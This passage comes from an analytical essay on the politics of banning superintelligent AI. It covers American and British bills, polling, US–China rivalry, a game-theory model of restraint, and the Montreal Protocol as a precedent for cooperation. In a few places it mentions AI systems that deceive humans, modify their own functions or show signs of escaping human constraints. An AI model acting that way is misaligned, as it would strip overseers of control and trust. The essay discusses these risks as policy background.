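Brendan Steinhauser's position shows how this vagueness can matter. He and the organisation he runs, the Alliance for Secure AI, both endorsed the Declaration, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence. When Sanders introduced a bill to prohibit it, Steinhauser praised him for taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His two positions may be consistent, because the Declaration's prohibition ends once scientists and the public are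 satisfied, while the bill's is permanent. But this is a large difference between two allies who both describe their aim as stopping superintelligence.

### The American and British bills

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled their bill on 23 September. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to twenty years in prison. The new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements on a ban.

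The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The bill would define the danger by what machines can do, but the case for it was partly about people. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) introduced it with a warning against letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" write their own rules.

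Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but both sponsors are leading progressives. Cappelletti wrote before the midterm elections that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and in late November it was still a proposal. The allies who had shared the stage in Washington had not united behind a law. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event, which added support for the idea, but only on the left.

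In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill on 8 September. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The first purpose listed in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

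The British campaigners come closer than the Americans to making AI itself the opponent. Sobel calls superintelligent AI a "national security threat", and the letter to Burnham describes a "national and international security threat". The British coalition of lawmakers also crosses party lines more than the American one. This suggests that politicians can unite against AI without a human opponent, although British politicians may have been less divided to begin with.

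Despite that unity, the government said the bill was not the right approach. It was willing to consider narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that a month later, ministers were still struggling to agree on which risks the rules should address. The bill's second reading, at which MPs can debate it in principle, was due on 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described the first such debate as still to come, so MPs had probably not debated Sobel's bill. Bills like his, from MPs outside the government, very rarely become law.

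### Whether voters are dividing by party

American voters seem less divided than their politicians, at least about general principles. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters on the Declaration's ideas. Voters chose between two visions of AI. In one, humans stay in charge, children are safe from manipulation and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the other, development moves fast, heavy rules are avoided and markets decide what works. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%, including 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's.

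The 16-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference would be roughly nine points with about 500 voters on each side. But large majorities of both groups chose the first vision. They may have done so for different reasons, because it combined several popular ideas. Neither vision mentioned China, as the institute describes them, so the poll cannot show what voters would choose if they thought strict rules would make America fall behind.

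The best-known number from this poll is also slightly uncertain. The press release for the Declaration says that 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and calls this the most popular principle. In the fuller account of the poll, 83% supported requiring an off-switch, 85% of voters wanted humans to have the authority and capacity to override AI, and 77% chose the option in which AI stays under human control. The discrepancy matters little because all of these are large majorities.

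Voters divide more when researchers ask about the economy. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues, who surveyed about 6,000 American and Canadian adults on how AI would affect such things as prices, product quality and jobs. They used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found four types of belief. Some people expected AI to help workers and lower prices, while others expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers.

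These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Those who felt threatened preferred rules that would delay or prevent job losses, and optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt. The beliefs also correlated with existing political preferences. Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily turn the differences into a partisan fight.

The two surveys are compatible, since a Republican and a Democrat can both want an off-switch and disagree about whether AI will raise wages. The off-switch matters more for an agreement on superintelligence, but views on wages could decide which party each of them trusts to negotiate it. If voters come to see a ban as a progressive cause, conservatives may turn against it because of who proposed it. In Myrick's first experiment on China, Trump's name widened the gap between the parties in a similar way. The parties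 may also be dividing over AI's environmental impact. Cappelletti reports a poll in which 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier, with Democrats accounting for much of the increase.

People could come to see AI as a partisan ally. In four studies with 1,752 people in the United States and Germany, Tobias Wingen and colleagues found that people trusted a language model more when its politics seemed similar to their own. To be an outgroup for all humans, AI would have to seem equally foreign to everyone, but a conservative may feel closer to a conservative chatbot than to a liberal neighbour.

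Agreeing that humans should stay in charge also doesn't settle which humans should be. Terence Dores Cruz and colleagues asked participants to review an algorithm's recommendations for dividing financial support between local people and immigrants. The reviewers often failed to correct the algorithm's mistakes and sometimes made them worse. Democrats and Republicans were biased in different ways. People disadvantaged by a biased decision might not have been reassured that a human had reviewed it.

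### China as the other opponent

At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump condemned a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". He added that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. On this view, a more powerful AI is a prize, and the opponent is the country that might get it first. According to Cappelletti, a central argument against sweeping restrictions is the fear that China would continue while America slowed down. Casar told reporters that some people had opposed the pause in his bill because it would begin without an international agreement.

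Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett (2026) tested whether this kind of rivalry makes people want lighter rules. Their four studies, reported in the same EASP programme, took place in the United States, Britain and Australia. The first was correlational and included 913 people. Those who felt more threatened by other groups were more likely to support deregulating AI. So were people who trusted AI, people who thought others failed to recognise their own group's greatness, and people who liked some groups to dominate others.

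The next two studies were experiments with 762 people in total. Messages about an outgroup developing AI made participants feel more threatened, but they did not increase explicit support for deregulation. In the last study, with 595 people, such messages made participants more willing to consent to the removal of existing rules. The effect worked through milder attitudes, such as tolerating the decision or thinking well of the leader who made it.

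Veitch and colleagues conclude that this rhetoric undermines regulation. Their results support a narrower version of that claim, because the messages did not make people ask for lighter rules. A government that already wants to remove a rule may not need anybody to ask, however. It only needs voters not to mind very much, and a foreign rival seems to help with that. (The summary does not say how large the effects were.)

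In Britain, only a minority wants to keep up with other countries on AI. In late 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, polled 1,928 adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 38% thought keeping pace with foreign countries on AI was important if it required lighter rules. But 89% agreed that companies should prove AI products safe before releasing them, even if that slowed things down. Fewer than a quarter disagreed that the government should put British AI companies first, even if that meant using less powerful AI. Respondents seemed to want British independence in AI more than they wanted to win a race. Americans might answer differently, because their country could win one.

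### Trump and a Chinese party journal

Trump's statements about AI varied in the autumn of 2026. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

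The same month, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, November 2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

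Trump judges guardrails mainly by how they affect the race with China. In the Qiushi essay, the danger comes from AI itself, and a country could lose control of it just as easily after winning the race. That is much closer to a common threat. If both governments held that view, each would have a reason to limit its own systems as well as the other's.

Each side can treat the other's warnings about AI as a move in the race. An essay in a party journal doesn't commit China to accepting inspectors, and a country that is behind gains something whenever the leader slows down, so American officials could read the essay as an attempt to catch up. Chinese officials can be just as suspicious. When Amodei published an essay about pacing AI development, a foreign ministry spokesman in Beijing answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according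 to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026).

### When fear outweighs rivalry

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section can show how much fear it would take to overcome this rivalry. In that game, each government gained one point by breaking a limit on AI, whatever the other did. Suppose that if either of them breaks it, there is now also a probability *q* of a disaster that costs both governments *D* points. If a government thinks the other will keep the limit with probability *p*, then on average:

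- keeping the limit is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *qD*);
- breaking it is worth *p*(4 − *qD*) + (1 − *p*)(2 − *qD*).

Subtracting the second from the first gives *pqD* − 1, so the government should keep the limit if its confidence in the other side, multiplied by the expected loss from a disaster, is greater than the one point it could gain by racing.

Suppose the disaster would mean a loss of 20 points. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance of it, the expected loss is two points, and the government should keep the limit if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. At a 25% chance, the expected loss is five points, and 20% confidence is enough. At a 4% chance, the government will race even if it is certain that the other will keep the limit.

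Trump's claim that the winner of superintelligence "wins" implies that the gain from racing is much larger than one point. If the gain were three points, a government that put the chance of disaster at 25% would need 60% confidence instead of 20%. The warning in *Qiushi* is instead about the probability and size of the disaster.

Mutual restraint also requires both governments to be afraid. Suppose the Chinese government thinks the chance of disaster is 25% and the American government thinks it is 4%. The Americans will race. If the Chinese know this, they will expect no American restraint and will race too, even though they are more frightened. Even two frightened governments may race if neither knows that the other is frightened.

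The case that rivalry will block an agreement is fairly strong at present. The leading country's president describes the gain from racing as enormous and has called the danger a hoax. Messages about foreign competition make voters more tolerant of a government that removes safety rules. Bannon's position suggests that even fear of AI may not help, because he wants tougher restrictions at home but still treats China as an opponent.

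The reason to think shared fear could prevail is that these beliefs can change quickly. Trump moved from "hoax" to accepting some guardrails in less than two months. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser, who would not endorse Sanders's ban, also wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Sanders compared the task to Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Gorbachev, which did not require Reagan to stop seeing him as a rival. A serious accident might persuade both governments of the danger at once, but it could also lead each to blame the other.

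The calculation assumes that a disaster would hurt both countries equally and is no more likely when two countries race than when one does. If a second racer adds to the danger, a government can hold back with less confidence in the other side, because its restraint helps even if the other side cheats. Inspectors could provide some of that confidence without making anyone more afraid, but they would need access to the laboratories, and a quarantine like the one Bannon proposes would make that much harder to get.

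## Agreement without a shared identity

An inspection treaty between the United States and China would bind two governments that see each other as rivals. If premise 1 of the objection is right, the treaty could not last, because the parties would lack cohesion. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied a similar problem inside countries, where people with deep disagreements must live under the same laws.

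### Different reasons for the same rule

In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that a constitutional democracy can keep its citizens' allegiance through an "overlapping consensus". Citizens with different religions and moral philosophies accept the same political principles, each for reasons that come from their own beliefs, without having to persuade one another. A devout Protestant, for example, may support religious toleration because she thinks God does not value forced worship, while an atheist supports it because he thinks governments should not judge beliefs.

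Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while doing so serves its interests. He thought toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century was such a truce, which either side would have ended if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people would go on supporting toleration after such a shift in power, because their reasons for it don't depend on who is stronger.

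This helps a critic of premise 1 less than it seems. People can apparently be committed to a rule without sharing an identity, but Rawls's example of a modus vivendi was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. He would probably have expected an AI treaty to fail once one side got far enough ahead. That expectation is close to premise 1, with commitment to the rule in place of loyalty to the group. He was also writing about citizens of a democracy, who already share some political ideas that a democracy and a one-party state do not.

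Some critics objected that a theory designed to win wide support is "political" in the wrong way, because it is only a compromise between the views people happen to hold. Rawls replied that he had worked out the principles first and looked for support afterwards. A more important criticism for treaties is that he was too pessimistic about self-interest. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, questions his claim that a modus vivendi is inherently unstable, a claim that depends on seeing self-interested people as unable to moderate their own demands. A government that expects to deal with the same partners for decades has a selfish reason to keep its word.

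The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks for less agreement than Rawls does. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) is named for cases in which people agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, but not on any fundamental principle. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because an obscure plant might provide a medicine. The inspection rule in the first section, which three governments accepted out of three different fears, was an agreement of this kind.

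People can also agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein (2007) describes such agreements in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*. They help people write constitutions but leave most of the hard decisions for later.

The main weakness of agreeing without shared reasons is that the parties have no common guide for new cases. Suppose the inspection rule covers AI systems above a certain size, and engineers then find a way to make much smaller systems just as capable. The government that fears losing control of AI will want to lower the limit. The government that mainly wanted to hold back a richer neighbour may prefer to keep the limit where it is if its own engineers made the discovery. The two then have to bargain again, and for that they would at least need a procedure for revising the rule, like the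 one in the Montreal Protocol.

### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, the same month Reagan spoke to the United Nations about an outside threat, 24 countries agreed in Montreal to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, every member of the United Nations later ratified the treaty. The parties therefore include India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and both Koreas.

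Many of them were reluctant at first. Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that an executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told American senators that the link with ozone was "purely speculative". The European Community, led by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, wanted to wait for more evidence, and some Europeans accused the Americans of scaremongering. The British government was listening to Imperial Chemical Industries, another large producer. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of the world's CFCs.

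By 1986 American companies had made progress on safe replacements for CFCs, and this changed their position. DuPont came out in favour of an international limit. Its motives are not entirely clear, but CFCs were not especially profitable, and a worldwide limit would create a market for replacements in which American companies had a head start. Europeans suspected that the Americans had already developed the replacements in secret. Imperial Chemical Industries later saw the same commercial opportunity and changed its position too.

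The American government also had a lot to gain. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing skin cancers and cataracts. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still get benefits worth $1,373 billion at the same cost.

Poorer countries had less reason to join. Sunstein suggests that some of them had little to gain because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. India at first resisted because it planned to expand its CFC production, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The treaty gave developing countries about ten extra years before their cuts began, and from 1990 a fund paid for by richer countries covered their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By May 2023, donors had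 contributed nearly $5.1 billion to the fund, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

The treaty also made it costly to stay out. *Article 4* required each member to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members, starting in January 1990. The economist Scott Barrett regards this as the main incentive to join. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he adds that the ban extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty therefore lost more customers each time another country joined.

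### How joining became the best choice

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows how a trade restriction can do this in a game with five countries. Each country decides whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone, such as a healthy ozone layer. A contribution gives 2 points to each of the five, including the contributor, but a country that doesn't contribute saves 5. Each country also gains 3 points from free trade with each partner.

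In the first version, all five trade freely whatever they decide. In the second, contributors trade freely only with other contributors, and the rest only with one another. One country's points then depend on how many of the other four contribute:

| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade not linked: contribute | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Trade not linked: stay out | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
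| Trade linked: contribute | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade linked: stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without the link, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because staying out is always worth 3 points more. All five stay out and get 17 each, although they could have had 22 each. With the link, it becomes a five-player stag hunt, because a country does better outside if only two others have joined (15 against 12) but better inside once three have (17 against 14).

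The link doesn't solve the problem of getting started. If nobody has joined, the first country to join falls from 17 points to 2. A country should join only if it expects more than 2.5 of the other four to join on average. If those four are equally likely to join, each must have a probability above 62.5%. Negotiators can avoid this danger by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it, so that nobody has to go first. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it controlled.

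Barrett and Dannenberg ran the game with German students, who played in groups of five for small amounts of money and knew each other only by number. In one treatment, one player's vote could introduce the link. Nineteen of the twenty groups tried it, and four of those failed to coordinate. In another treatment, the link needed three votes, and players who voted for it had to contribute. Nineteen groups tried it in this treatment too, and almost all succeeded. The difference was larger when joining was profitable only if all four others joined. Fewer than half of the groups succeeded when one vote was enough, compared with three-quarters when four players had to commit.

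This counts against premise 1, since the players had no rival group and very little reason to be loyal to each other. They needed a good rule for starting. But the players were students who could lose only a few euros, and governments have much more to fear from a failed agreement.

The real treaty is a stronger test of premise 1 if countries could have gained by breaking it. Sunstein argues that ozone was never a standard prisoner's dilemma, because the United States and several other countries would have gained by acting alone. Barrett agrees that the starting conditions were unusually good, but thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight. The two views are compatible. American compliance is weak evidence against premise 1, because the United States had nothing to gain by cheating. India is a better test, because it joined a treaty with countries it had no special loyalty to, even though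 that meant giving up an industry it wanted to expand. It joined for money and market access, which premise 1 leaves out.

### A penalty and an enemy

A defender of the objection could say that the Montreal Protocol's members also held together against an outgroup, the countries that stayed outside the treaty. Members threatened to stop trading with those countries.

The threat was real, but it was aimed at what those countries did. According to an official message from the Global Atmosphere Division about the 1993 deadlines, a non-member could escape the trade ban without joining the treaty if it showed that it complied with the controls. An enemy can't usually end hostilities by showing that it follows the rules. Barrett also reports that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough.

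Members also wanted the outsiders to join. In the linked game, each new contributor gives every country already inside 5 points, 2 from the contribution and 3 from trade. A group that needed an enemy to stay together would instead have an incentive to keep somebody out.

A more direct test is what happened once there were no outsiders. By the end of 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty. If the treaty had depended on having non-members, it should then have weakened. Instead, in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to also cut hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. The defender can fairly reply that most of the expensive work was over by then, so the members needed little cohesion.

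Violators could also have become an outgroup. After 2012, emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 rose unexpectedly, and scientists using air samples from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again within a few years. The other members put pressure on China, but the treaty didn't depend on having China or any later violator as an opponent.

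### Whether people's values are converging

In World Values Survey data from 76 countries, national averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions that interviewers asked in every round from 1981 to 2022. Some people who hope for worldwide agreement expect trade, travel and the internet to make people's values more alike, but these results suggest otherwise. The largest changes concerned tolerance and obedience. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the first surveys to 18% in the latest, while the share of Pakistanis who did rose from 32% to 49%.

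Countries in the same region became more alike, however, and the global divergence has slowed. Forty questions also can't cover everything people value. But the Montreal Protocol went from an idea to universal ratification during the same period. Australians and Pakistanis had not come to want the same things for their children, so that kind of convergence can't explain the agreement.

Human societies seem to share some very general moral rules. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable.

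A treaty could draw on some of these rules, especially the one about returning favours. But the list also includes bravery, which people often show when fighting another group, and helping one's own group. A minister who cheats on an AI treaty to give her country an advantage could say she was helping her group. The study shows that people everywhere approve of these things, but not which they put first when two of them conflict.

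People in different countries agree more about the need to regulate AI than about how worried to be about it. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70% of people said AI needed regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries the same year, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

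Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government and 53% the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% China. So many people might accept a common rule but object to either of the two leading AI powers enforcing it. A treaty that let a broader body choose the inspectors would avoid some of that distrust.

### What governments have signed on AI

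Governments have already agreed on several texts about AI. In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China, which has one of the world's largest surveillance systems, was among the states that adopted it. The recommendation is not legally binding.

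Barrett describes the same problem with the UN's 1992 climate convention. Nearly every country had joined, and compliance was "perfect", but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. He warns that adding penalties may not help, because countries that expect to face them may insist on weaker obligations. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence of cohesion unless they have given something up.

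The summit declarations on AI have a similar weakness. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England warning of catastrophic harm from AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the next major text, in Paris in February 2025. In New Delhi a year later, the United States and China joined more than eighty countries in calling for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust". These are agreements on abstractions, in Sunstein's sense. Each government can decide for itself what "secure" means, so it can sign without changing any laboratory's plans.

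The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel published its first report on 1 July. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The following week, governments, companies and academics spent two days in Geneva discussing how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the new organisers to build the next meeting around the panel's findings.

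None of this obliges a government to make major concessions, such as stopping a training run or admitting a foreign inspector. The panel could still matter, because scientific assessments helped prepare the way for the ozone treaty. But scientists could point to a visible hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, whereas the AI panel itself warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel also has to keep governments' trust while staying independent of them. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like this lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

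### Why AI is harder than ozone

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several advantages the ozone negotiators had. The danger was easy to explain, scientists agreed on its causes, substitutes were available, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Experts still disagree about how likely an AI disaster is, and the most powerful systems have no obvious substitute, although narrower systems might do some of the same work.

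Payments would also have to work differently. The ozone fund paid poor countries to give up something that rich countries were also giving up. The countries with the most to lose from a limit on AI are the richest and most powerful, and nobody could easily pay them to accept it. Poorer countries might join in return for access to advanced AI systems, but their restraint matters less for now.

Cheating is also harder to detect. CFCs escape into the air, where scientists in other countries can measure them, but training an AI system leaves no such trace. Inspectors could track advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and look for data centres that use a great deal of electricity. They would then need the owner's cooperation, or technology that reliably reports on the chips, to find out what the chips were doing. A finished system is also much easier to move than a chemical plant,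 because people can copy it.

The largest difference may be the reward for cheating. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a country gains 3 points by not contributing but loses 12 if the other four stop trading with it. The last outsider will join as long as the gain is below 12. Suppose a government believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, and puts the gain at 20. If everyone else has joined, it gets 30 points outside the agreement and 22 inside. It would prefer that nobody joined, which would give it 34. The other countries would have to make exclusion cause a much larger loss, but they may depend too heavily on the United States or China to cut either of them off.

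The ozone treaty could also survive some cheating. The illegal CFC-11 emissions continued for several years before other countries found the source, and they did only limited harm to the ozone layer. If a laboratory secretly built an AI system that nobody could control, other countries might not have several years to find it.
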